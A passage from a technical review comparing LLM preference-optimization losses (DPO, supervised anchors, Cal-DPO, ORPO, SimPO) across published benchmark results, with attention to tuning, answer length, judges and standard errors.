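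DPO has $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ in place of the maximum, so the two losses differ only on pairs that the reference model ranks incorrectly.

Five supervised weights from 0.01 to 0.5 were tested on a Llama-3-8B model with supervised chat training. The best was 0.03, the only one with reported results. The last column gives the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one.

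| Loss | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Chosen response more probable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9 |
| DPO+NLL, weight 0.03 | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3 |
| HyPO | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 |

Adding the supervised term raised the length-controlled score by 1.8 points but did not raise the raw score. Yuan and colleagues give no standard errors, but Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, report standard errors of about 0.8 points for models with similar scores on the same benchmark. If the errors are independent, the gain is about 1.6 times its standard error.

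Even that overstates the evidence, because Yuan and colleagues chose the weight using AlpacaEval 2 itself. If all five weights had produced equally good models, we would still expect the best of the five scores to exceed their average by about 0.9 points, or half the reported gain. This estimate assumes independent errors. Accounting for the fact that the models answered the same questions would lower it, while accounting for variation between training runs would raise it. DPO had no such extra round of tuning in this comparison. HyPO's lead doesn't have the same problem, since here it used DPO's settings unchanged.

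The missing scores for the other four weights matter more, because without them we can't tell whether performance peaks at 0.03 or is flat up to 0.5. The share of correctly ordered pairs rose by only 0.4 points, so the chosen term may have been weighted too lightly to have much effect. The paper doesn't report how the term affected the likelihood of the chosen responses.

Yuan and colleagues tested weights only up to 0.5, where the two losses start out about equal, to keep the supervised term from dominating training. But losses of equal value can have gradients of different sizes. If the supervised term averages over tokens and $\beta$ is 0.01, a weight of 0.5 gives it half of DPO's initial gradient with respect to the log-probability of a 200-token chosen response, so the sweep ended before the supervised term matched DPO.

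HyPO's headline result is also harder to compare with DPO's than the results in the table above. The full method reaches a length-controlled win rate of 34.7 from the same starting model, but it uses a reference model already trained with SimPO and a fixed margin by which the chosen response must lead. These two additions account for 5.9 points of its 10.4-point lead over DPO. The ablation doesn't include DPO with the better reference model, so it doesn't show how much of the 5.9 points DPO could also have gained.

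### Published weights on a common scale

A supervised weight is hard to interpret without the form of the supervised term and the value of $\beta$. To compare several published settings, the table divides the supervised term's weight on a 200-token chosen response by the preference loss's weight at the start of training. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes a model family that many of these studies start from, reports a supervised weight of 0.2 and a $\beta$ of 0.1. For Yuan and colleagues, the table uses the $\beta$ from their DPO baseline, which they presumably kept when they added the supervised term.

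| Source | Supervised weight | β | Summed or averaged | Relative strength at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | averaged | 0.1 |
| Leng and colleagues | 1 | 5, with log-ratios divided by length | averaged | 0.4 |
| Cho and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | summed in the formula | 20, or 0.1 if the code averages |
| Llama 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | not specified | 0.02 if averaged, 4 if summed |
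| Yuan and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.01 | summed in the formula, probably averaged in the code | 0.03 if averaged, 6 if summed |

On this scale, the weight that Yuan and colleagues preferred is about a third as strong as the one Pang and colleagues used for mathematics. Yuan and colleagues' raw weight is 33 times smaller, but their $\beta$ is ten times smaller, which makes the DPO term ten times weaker and offsets most of the difference.

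If Llama 3 also averaged, the anchor weight started at 0.02 and 0.03 in the two general-use recipes, and at 0.1 and 0.4 in the two mathematics recipes. That fits the pattern of results, but there are only two recipes of each kind, and nobody has published the same sweep on both kinds of data.

DPO-Positive can't be placed on the scale because its penalty is zero at the start of training. None of these studies reports a sweep of $\lambda$. Cal-DPO has no separate weight, so $\beta$ alone sets the strength of its anchor.

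Recent recipes differ on whether to keep the supervised term. Leng and colleagues keep it with a weight of 1 for groups of responses, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends the same weight for reasoning. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of change to DPO on chat and left the supervised term, among others, out of their final method.

### Losses with and without their supervised term

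ORPO makes a useful test because it adds a preference term to ordinary supervised training, and one can train with the preference term alone. Let $p(y)$ be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities under the model in training. The loss is

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

where this $\lambda$ weights the preference term and has nothing to do with DPO-Positive's. ORPO's inventors meant it for a base model that had received no supervised training. Gorbatovski and colleagues asked whether it would work better as a second stage, with a separate supervised stage before it and no supervised term in the loss. They did the same with ASFT, a related loss that raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one without comparing the two.

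The experiments first trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback's chosen responses, then applied the preference losses to the same dataset. They tested three learning rates for the second stage.

| Training after the supervised stage | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| ORPO, preference term only | 24.1 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| ORPO with its supervised term | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
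| ASFT, preference term only | 16.4 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
| ASFT with its supervised term | 11.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| DPO | 23.4 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

The supervised term lowered ORPO's score on the length-controlled measure by 10.7 points, nearly ten standard errors, and ASFT's by 5 points. Without it, ORPO matched DPO on that measure. This is the clearest evidence so far that a supervised term can greatly lower a chat score even when training is otherwise well tuned, and it helps explain why released ORPO models score so poorly in other people's comparisons.

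The supervised term was heavy here. With both weights at 1 and an average token probability of 0.5 for both responses, it starts with the same weight on the chosen response as the preference term, a relative strength of 1 on the scale above. The search over $\lambda$ for the version without a separate supervised stage covered 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and 1 did best. The supervised weight stayed at 1, so that setting had the lightest anchor relative to the preference term, and the search included nothing lighter. A supervised term at a thirtieth of that strength, as in the sweep by Yuan and colleagues, might have done no harm.

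The supervised term also repeated the model's earlier training on the same chosen responses, as in the IFEval experiments by Cho and colleagues.

In RainbowPO, the chosen answers came from the model being trained. Zhao and colleagues sampled five answers per UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. They then trained on the pairs for three epochs with DPO and several modifications of it. Dividing the log-ratios by length raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 41.9 to 44.3. Adding a supervised term to this length-normalized version lowered the length-controlled win rate to 39.9, a drop of about four standard errors, and the raw win rate from 42.4 to 38.7. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the length-controlled win rate fell by only one point and the raw win rate did not fall.

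The model had written the chosen responses itself, so this drop is hard to explain by the view that anchors hurt chat because they teach the style of weaker models. A more plausible explanation is that the supervised term outweighs the preference signal. That would also explain why ORPO, trained on the same pairs for one pass, left the model's length-controlled win rate unchanged at 22.9, while DPO raised it to 38.0 and CPO, which also has a supervised term, raised it to 31.9.

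The main text of RainbowPO doesn't give the weight on the supervised term. Its formula sums that term over tokens but divides the preference term by length. If the code does the same, even a small weight would make the supervised term dominant. The result shows that a supervised term can hurt with on-policy data, but a developer can't use it to determine which weights to avoid.

### Cal-DPO after a full search

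Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned Cal-DPO more thoroughly than any other study has, though they did not test DPO+NLL or DPO-Positive. They first trained models on UltraChat, a large set of chat dialogues, and then trained them on UltraFeedback with each of eight losses. For each loss they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and, with one exception, four learning rates. The table shows the best result for some of the losses. They trained ORPO without its supervised term and with an added $\beta$.

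| Loss | Llama 3.2 3B: length-controlled / raw | Llama 3.2 3B: Arena-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B: length-controlled / raw | Llama 3.1 8B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.4 | 10.3 / 5.4 | 2.6 |
| DPO | 11.4 / 11.8 | 6.8 | 26.8 / 23.7 | 19.0 |
| SimPO | 10.6 / 11.9 | 6.4 | 27.7 / 25.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 / 12.2 | 6.6 | 28.3 / 28.6 | 20.9 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 / 10.2 | 4.8 | 23.2 / 18.9 | 15.2 |
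| APO-zero | 10.4 / 11.2 | 6.0 | 23.2 / 19.0 | 17.3 |

Here, at 8B, Cal-DPO achieved 78% of DPO's improvement over the starting model on the length-controlled measure, up from 15% in the comparison by Pang, Zhu and colleagues. The studies used different judges and different versions of Llama, so tuning isn't the only cause of the change, but it is the most obvious one, since $\beta$ was untuned in their comparison. Cal-DPO still trails DPO by 3.6 points at 8B, which is a little over three standard errors, and by about one at 3B. On a third task, summarizing Reddit posts with a 3B model, GPT-4o preferred DPO's summaries to the reference ones in 91.2% of 500 cases and Cal-DPO's in 91.4%, but with both rates this high, a difference would be hard to see.

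The tuned $\beta$ also changes what the result measures, because it makes the anchor weak relative to the part of the loss that separates the two responses. At 8B the best value was 0.0003, below the range of 0.001 to 0.1 that Xiao and colleagues had searched, and it sets the targets for the log-ratios at +1,667 and −1,667. For the worked pair with log-ratios of −2 and −10, the anchor then contributes a push of 12, while the separating part contributes 3,325. Even at 0.003, the largest value in the search at 8B, the separating part would be 27 times stronger than the anchor. In the first version of their paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that the direction of Cal-DPO's gradient approaches DPO's as $\beta$ goes to zero.

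So the tuned Cal-DPO had hardly any anchor on such a pair, and its deficit isn't evidence that strong anchoring hurts. The remaining difference from DPO is how much each method reduces a pair's weight as the pair becomes easy. Once the gap between the log-ratios reaches 300, DPO at its best $\beta$ of 0.003 has reduced the pair's weight by 42%, but Cal-DPO has reduced it by only 9%, so more of Cal-DPO's training goes to pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

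Gorbatovski and colleagues give a broader version of this explanation. They divide losses into pairwise ones, which depend on the difference between the two responses' scores, and pointwise ones, which push each response up or down on its own. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, while Cal-DPO, APO-zero, ASFT and a loss called NCA are pointwise. At 8B, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones on every measure. If the distinction made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 70, which corresponds to the p-value of 0.014 reported in the final version of the paper. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B, but the results at 3B were mixed.

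They hypothesize that a pointwise loss uses some of the model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't affect the ranking. Such shifts don't change a pairwise loss. This is also why DPO can lower the probability of chosen responses, so on this account the property that permits displacement helps the model learn rankings. In support, they trained tiny networks to rank numbers. With one hidden unit, networks trained with the pairwise loss ranked 44% of test cases correctly, compared with 42% for the pointwise loss. With three hidden units, the figures were 89% and 71%.

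The hypothesis fits Cal-DPO only in part, because the tuned version barely pushed on the shared level of the two scores. Learning rates may also help explain the split between pairwise and pointwise losses. At 8B, three of the four pointwise losses did best at 0.0000003, the lowest rate searched, so they might have done better at an even lower one. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate, 0.000001, and might also have improved above the range searched. A single lucky setting doesn't explain the split, since in the final version the three best settings of each pairwise loss had a higher average than the three best of any pointwise loss.

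### DPO and SimPO after more tuning

SimPO usually beats DPO by several points on AlpacaEval 2, but some of the lead depends on how long and how carefully the experimenters trained DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates from three studies.

| Study and starting model | Training | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | one pass, two values of β and two learning rates | 24.3 | 30.7 | 6.4 |
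| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | one pass, six values of β and four learning rates for DPO | 26.8 | 27.7 | 0.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | one pass | 38.0 | 48.0 | 10.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | three passes, further tuning | 43.7 | 48.4 | 4.8 |

The two rows from Zhao and colleagues are the most informative because they share a starting model and a dataset. Two more passes and further tuning raised DPO by 5.7 points and SimPO by 0.4, halving SimPO's lead. Its lead in raw win rate fell from 3.8 points to 0.6. A study that trained both losses for one pass would have reported a much larger advantage for SimPO than a study that trained each for as long as suited it.

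Yuan and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 0.003 worked best at 8B, which is below both. Yuan and colleagues also picked settings by validation loss, which isn't comparable across values of $\beta$. For the same log-ratio gap of 20, the DPO loss is 0.13 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 0.60 when it is 0.01, though the two models rank the pair equally well. Yuan and colleagues used some checkpoints released by Meng and colleagues, so they may not have tuned every baseline themselves.

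By contrast, Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO more than SimPO at 8B, trying 24 combinations of settings for DPO and seven for SimPO. They used one learning rate for SimPO, 0.0000006, and kept the ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$ fixed, because Meng and colleagues had already tuned SimPO on the same data. Picking the best of 24 noisy scores inflates a result somewhat more than picking the best of seven, so SimPO's true lead may be larger than 0.8 points.

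They conclude that after tuning, all the losses perform about the same as DPO or worse. This slightly overstates their results, because ORPO's raw win rate at 8B is 4.9 points above DPO's, or 2.7 standard errors, although the two are close on the length-controlled measure. Their results support the narrower claim that no loss clearly beats a well-tuned DPO on the length-controlled measure.

### How far the settings alone can move a score

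The sizes of these tuning effects provide a baseline for judging reported differences between losses. The table lists changes in length-controlled win rate that came from changing settings while the anchor stayed the same. The first three rows come from Zhao and colleagues and the last two from Gorbatovski and colleagues, who compared tuned values of $\beta$ with a fixed value of 1 on Llama 3.1 8B.

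| Change | Loss | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes over the data instead of one | DPO | +3.9 |
| Further tuning of the three-pass run | DPO | +1.8 |
| A different learning-rate warm-up | Length-normalized DPO with a modified reference | +1.1 |
| Tuned β | ORPO without its supervised term | +3.5 |
| Tuned β | ASFT without its supervised term | +8.3 |

Yuan and colleagues gained 1.8 points from the supervised term, the same amount Zhao and colleagues gained from a further round of tuning DPO. Unequal tuning alone could produce differences of up to about four points, which would cover most of the reported improvements of N-DPO, Cal-DPO's rivals and similar methods over plain DPO. The five-point deficits of the anchored models in the study by Pang, Zhu and colleagues are close to that limit, and ORPO's loss of 10.7 points with its supervised term exceeds it.

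Whether a change helps or hurts can depend on the rest of the setup. RainbowPO found that requiring DPO to reach a fixed gap of any size didn't help, while Yuan and colleagues gained 1.5 to 2.1 points from requiring a fixed gap in HyPO. Blending the reference model with SimPO's fixed gap lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.7 points when added to plain DPO and raised it by 3.2 when added to length-normalized DPO. An anchor that Zhao and colleagues tested only on length-normalized DPO might therefore have behaved differently on plain DPO.

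The supervised stage before preference training can matter more than any of these settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, then applied each loss with its best settings. Increasing the share of data from 3% to 5% more than doubled the final length-controlled win rate, and about 10% was enough to reach at least 95% of the full-dataset result. The ranking of the losses also changed with the amount of data. ASFT beat every other pointwise loss, as well as SimPO and ORPO, with 3% of the data, but finished last of the eight losses with the full dataset.

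## How answer length, judge and benchmark change the ranking

Retuning a loss can change its AlpacaEval 2 score by several points, and changing the evaluation can shift it more. Three papers report length-controlled win rates of 9.37%, 18.2% and 24.3% for Llama-3-8B after plain DPO on UltraFeedback, and their results differ on whether SimPO does better. The apparent benefit of an anchor also depends on answer length, the judge model and the benchmark.

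### Why preference training lengthens answers

In most preference data, the chosen response tends to be longer, so a model can reduce its loss partly by writing more. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that DPO strengthens this effect by summing log-ratios over tokens. For example, if every token has a log-ratio of 0.02, a chosen response of 300 tokens totals 6 and a rejected one of 200 tokens totals 4. The loss is then computed from a gap of 2, even though the log-ratio per token is the same in both responses. If the chosen response were the 200-token one, the gap would be −2.

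This example assumes positive log-ratios. If likelihood displacement has pushed every token's log-ratio to −0.02, the longer response has the lower sum, which counts against it. Whatever the sign, a longer response contributes more terms to the gradient and so has more influence on each update.

The study tested the effect on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen response was always longer in the first set and always shorter in the second. After DPO on the first set, the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model averaged 50.99 on five benchmarks. After DPO on the second, it averaged 40.59 and scored only 6.00 on IFEval. The study's own method, SamPO, compares equal numbers of randomly sampled tokens from the two responses. Training on the second set with SamPO instead of DPO raised the average to 49.73, so summing over all tokens does matter, though this test measured accuracy and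 not answer length.

Dividing DPO's log-ratios by response length helps only on some data. Meng and colleagues found that this raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% for a Mistral-7B model trained on UltraFeedback's original pairs, where chosen responses tend to be longer than rejected ones. It lowered the rate from 26.8% to 21.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained on pairs of its own responses that were similar in length.

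### What the length correction does

The correction on AlpacaEval 2 fits a logistic regression to the judge's decisions. In simplified form, the probability that the tested model wins on prompt $x$ is

$$\sigma\big(a + b_x + c\,h(\Delta_x)\big)$$

where $a$ reflects the model's quality, $b_x$ the difficulty of the prompt, and $h(\Delta_x)$ the difference in length between the two answers. The length-controlled win rate is the average of this probability with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's. The regression can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it removes the average advantage of both.

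A model that writes less than the opponent should therefore gain from the correction, and one that writes more should lose. Meng and colleagues' detailed results for 40 models fit this pattern closely. All 31 models whose answers averaged under 1,950 characters have a higher corrected rate than raw rate, and none of the nine with longer answers does. (The paper's main results assign three of the Llama-3-8B scores to different losses, but the detailed ones are more consistent with the measured lengths.)

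Correcting for length can reverse a comparison. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, CPO's answers averaged 3,245 characters and DPO's averaged 1,808. CPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO (28.8% to 24.9%) but a lower length-corrected one (23.8% to 26.8%). On Arena-Hard, which had no length correction, CPO led by 22.6% to 16.3%. Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours longer answers.

### Measured answer lengths

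Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, compared DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO over a wide range of settings. They trained Phi-3 Medium on preference pairs about safety and tested it on dialogue prompts from another dataset. In the best run for each method, DPO's answers averaged 119.8 tokens, length-normalized DPO's were 15.9% shorter (about 101 tokens), and SimPO's were 22.9% shorter (about 92). The average reward-model scores of the three runs were within 3% of each other.

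No answer could exceed 256 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how long the longest would have been. SimPO's settings were chosen from 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, but DPO's from only five values of $\beta$. The difference in length shrank when Ahrabian and colleagues included runs with weaker settings. None of the three losses has an anchor, so the experiment is evidence only about length normalization.

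SimPO sometimes produces longer answers than DPO. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, its AlpacaEval 2 answers were 13 to 26% longer than DPO's for three starting models and 3% shorter for the fourth.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance* provides the best measurements for an anchored loss. It tested DPO+NLL under the name Hybrid DPO+SFT. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens.

| Model and training data | Starting model | DPO | DPO+NLL | SimPO |
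|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B, UltraFeedback | 262 | 372 | 308 | 336 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 421 | 422 | 380 | 375 |
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue | not reported | 250 | 41 | 15 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Reddit summaries | not reported | 54 | 41 | 32 |

The supervised term shortened DPO's answers in all four cases. On Tulu 2 it removed 58% of the lengthening that DPO had caused. The large drop on dialogue may instead have come mainly from teaching the model to end its answers. With four of the losses in that test, including DPO, answers averaged between 246 and 254 tokens, as if many had run on until they reached a limit of about 256.

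The effect of shorter answers varied by task, contrary to the usual assumption that judge models favour long ones. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each Pythia model with those of its starting model. Adding the supervised term raised DPO's win rate on dialogue from 74.5% to 86.1% and lowered it on summaries from 61.0% to 45.7%. Both changes are more than three standard errors. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred SimPO's 15-token replies in 78.9% of comparisons, although many left out necessary content and some contained little more than "Sure!".

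A supervised term doesn't guarantee short answers. CPO has one, but in Meng and colleagues' experiments its AlpacaEval 2 answers were 15 to 79% longer than DPO's. A likely reason is that CPO compares total log-probabilities without a reference model. If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, a chosen response of 300 tokens starts 50 below a rejected one of 200, and training has to make long text more probable to close the gap. DPO removes this starting difference by subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities. ORPO also has a supervised term but averages log-probabilities over tokens, and its answers were 0 to 12% longer than DPO's.

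### Lengths inferred from win rates

The studies that tested DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO on chat report win rates but not answer lengths. A raw win rate well above the length-corrected one suggests long answers, but this evidence is indirect because the gap also depends on the judge and the score itself.

In the Llama-3-8B results from Pang, Zhu and colleagues, the raw win rate is 2.0 times the corrected one for DPO+NLL, 1.8 times for DPO, 1.6 times for Cal-DPO and 0.9 times for DPO-Positive. DPO-Positive therefore probably wrote the shortest answers of the four, and the ratios don't suggest that DPO+NLL wrote shorter answers than DPO. The results from Im and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the measured lengths. On two of their three starting models, adding the supervised term raised the raw rate relative to the corrected one, which suggests longer answers.

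Pang, Zhu and colleagues credit the supervised stage of MixDPO with counteracting DPO's tendency toward long answers, and they cite MixDPO's better length-controlled win rate as evidence. That rate is weak evidence about length, because it can also improve when answers get better. On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO's raw win rate is 36.65%, 2.5 times its length-controlled rate of 14.42%. Judging by this ratio, its answers were probably longer than DPO's. The ratio rose to 3.9 when they raised the rating threshold to 1, which moved more pairs into the supervised stage.

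The supervised stage could still have shortened answers compared with the DPO stage just before it, but checking this would require measuring answer length after each stage. On Mistral-7B, MixDPO's raw rate is slightly below its corrected rate, so there is no sign of long answers.

### The same losses in different papers

The table compares AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama-3-8B models that received supervised chat training and then preference training on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw one.

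| Loss | Meng and colleagues | Pang, Zhu and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 / 15.5 | 9.37 / 16.77 | 24.3 / 21.9 |
| SimPO | 22.0 / 20.3 | 6.77 / 14.04 | 30.7 / 26.2 |
| KTO | 14.2 / 12.4 | 4.27 / 3.98 | 23.6 / 20.3 |
| CPO | 12.3 / 13.7 | 4.25 / 9.69 | 22.3 / 24.6 |

All three studies used GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent. Meng and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues also used the same preview version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but Pang, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1.

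Meng and colleagues sampled the Llama answers at a temperature of 0.9, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. They chose this value after trying five temperatures on a DPO model and used it for every loss, so any bias should favour DPO. Yuan and colleagues followed established protocols, including this one, but generated answers with a newer version of the vLLM software. Pang, Zhu and colleagues report neither a temperature nor a chat template, the formatting that marks where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins.

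Both studies rank the four losses in the same order by length-controlled score, although Yuan and colleagues' scores are 6 to 10 points higher than Meng and colleagues'. Differences in tuning probably explain some of the increase. DPO's score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is nearly the same in the two studies (40.3 and 40.9), so the newer software can't simply have raised every score.

The results from Pang, Zhu and colleagues are harder to explain because they tested the checkpoints that Meng and colleagues had released. SimPO led DPO by 4.8 points on the raw win rate in the original evaluation but trailed it by 2.7 points in the retest. If the errors are independent, this reversal is about three standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

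The judge probably explains the generally low scores. Three groups tested the released SimPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With versions of GPT-4 as the judge, Meng and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, and *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance* reported 43.4%. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Pang, Zhu and colleagues got 24.7%. SimPO still beat DPO on this starting model, by 24.7% to 19.5%, so GPT-4.1 doesn't always rank DPO higher.

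A stricter judge can't explain all the score changes for the other Llama-3-8B models. Between the first study and the second, the starting model's raw win rate more than doubled, from 4.6 to 10.19, while DPO's rose by about a point and KTO's fell by two-thirds. In the first study, the starting model's answers were short, averaging 1,082 characters, and the length correction raised its score. In the second, the correction lowered its score from 10.19 to 3.73, as it would for a model with very long answers.

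One possible cause, guessed from the scores, is a template or stopping rule that let some models keep writing after finishing an answer. The Mistral-7B starting model shows no such change of direction, which would fit a fault specific to the Llama setup. If the guess is right, the way Pang, Zhu and colleagues generated answers partly explains both the low length-controlled scores for the anchored Llama models and DPO's lead over SimPO.

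The judge can also change how much an anchor appears to hurt performance. In RainbowPO, most of the performance loss from the supervised term disappeared when Llama-3-70B was the judge.

### Which differences exceed the published standard errors

Pang, Zhu and colleagues publish standard errors from AlpacaEval's own software, including 1.32 points for DPO on Llama-3-8B. That figure belongs to the raw win rate. For a rate of 16.77% on 805 questions, the usual formula gives

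$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1677 \times 0.8323}{805}} = 0.0132$$

so 1.32 is not the uncertainty of the length-controlled score of 9.37. Most of their other errors fit the formula equally well. MixDPO's doesn't, since its raw rate implies about 1.70 points and they report 0.92.

The same formula gives errors for the anchored models, whose published results include none. The table compares raw win rates on Llama-3-8B, treating the two models' errors as independent.

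| Comparison | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| DPO above SimPO | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| DPO+NLL above Cal-DPO | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Cal-DPO above DPO-Positive | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Starting model above DPO+NLL | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Starting model above DPO-Positive | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| MixDPO above DPO | 19.9 | 9.2 |

DPO's lead over each anchored model is at least five standard errors, but its lead over SimPO is uncertain. SimPO's raw rate is published as 14.04 but appears as 13.17 in the table of standard errors, and the lower figure would make the raw gap two standard errors. The length-controlled gap of 2.6 points is about 2.3 standard errors if each score has a standard error of 0.8 points, as Gorbatovski and colleagues found for higher scores.

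DPO-Positive ranks clearly last among the three anchors by raw rate, but their length-controlled rates differ by only 0.3 points. Their apparent ranking on this model may therefore mostly reflect answer length.

On Mistral-7B, the standard error of the raw rate is 0.75 points for DPO and 0.80 for SimPO, so SimPO's lead of 0.75 points is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. MixDPO's lead of 2.0 points over DPO is only 1.7 standard errors. Meng and colleagues report similar standard errors, from 0.7 to 1.4 points, but often larger differences between losses. For example, SimPO's lead over DPO in raw rate is about 2.9 standard errors on Llama-3-8B and 5.3 on Mistral-7B.

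A new sample of answers at a temperature of 0.9 would add variation that none of these errors includes.

### Chat, instructions and mathematics

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance* scored the same DPO+NLL models on chat, IFEval and GSM8K. The studies that disagreed about anchors had not done this. Meng and colleagues ran a similar test of SimPO with a supervised term, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses, ranked by a stronger reward model. The table gives the change in points from adding the supervised term.

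| Loss and starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Tulu 2 13B | −1.6 | −3.0 | +1.2 | −1.6 |
| DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −2.6 | −3.2 | +14.0 | 0.0 |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −12.3 | −11.0 | not tested | +8.4 |

Adding the supervised term lowered the chat score in every comparison. Under DPO, the two raw drops are 2.1 and 1.5 standard errors. Correcting for length makes them smaller, especially on Tulu 2, where shorter answers may account for about half of the raw drop. Under SimPO, the drop is more than five standard errors. In that comparison, as in RainbowPO, the model had written the chosen responses itself.

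DPO+NLL scored 65.8 on IFEval, compared with 51.8 for DPO. This 14-point gain is the largest reported for an anchor on that benchmark. The scores match whole numbers of IFEval's 834 instructions, with 549 followed after DPO+NLL and 432 after DPO. The gain is over four standard errors even if only the 541 prompts count as independent. But SimPO scored 60.4 without an anchor, so much of the improvement is possible without one. On Tulu 2, the gain is small enough to be noise.

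For mathematics, the ranking depends on how researchers run GSM8K. In Meng and colleagues' tests, DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 68.7 to 49.8, while CPO kept it at 67.4. CPO also beat DPO by 11 points on Mistral-7B and 8 on Llama-3-8B, but trailed it by less than 2 on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Meng and colleagues suggest that supervised terms protect mathematical ability, which would also explain SimPO's 8.4-point gain.

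Other groups measured much smaller drops in score, leaving less for likelihood anchoring to recover. Meng and colleagues reported a score of 50.7 for the SimPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance* reported 72.9 for what appears to be the same released model, only about two points below its starting model. That study used eight worked examples in the prompt and Meng and colleagues used five, but this difference seems too small to explain 22 points. Similarly, the DPO version of Llama-3-8B scored 38.7 in the original paper and 52.5 when Pang, Zhu and colleagues tested it. They apparently used a subset of 200 problems, which is not enough to explain so large a gap.

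Meng and colleagues mention a mismatched chat template as a possible cause of their low scores. A model can solve a problem and still get no credit if its answer isn't in the format the scoring program requires. The supervised term may have preserved this format more than the ability to solve the problems. Rescoring the saved answers with a program that accepts more formats would help separate formatting errors from wrong answers.
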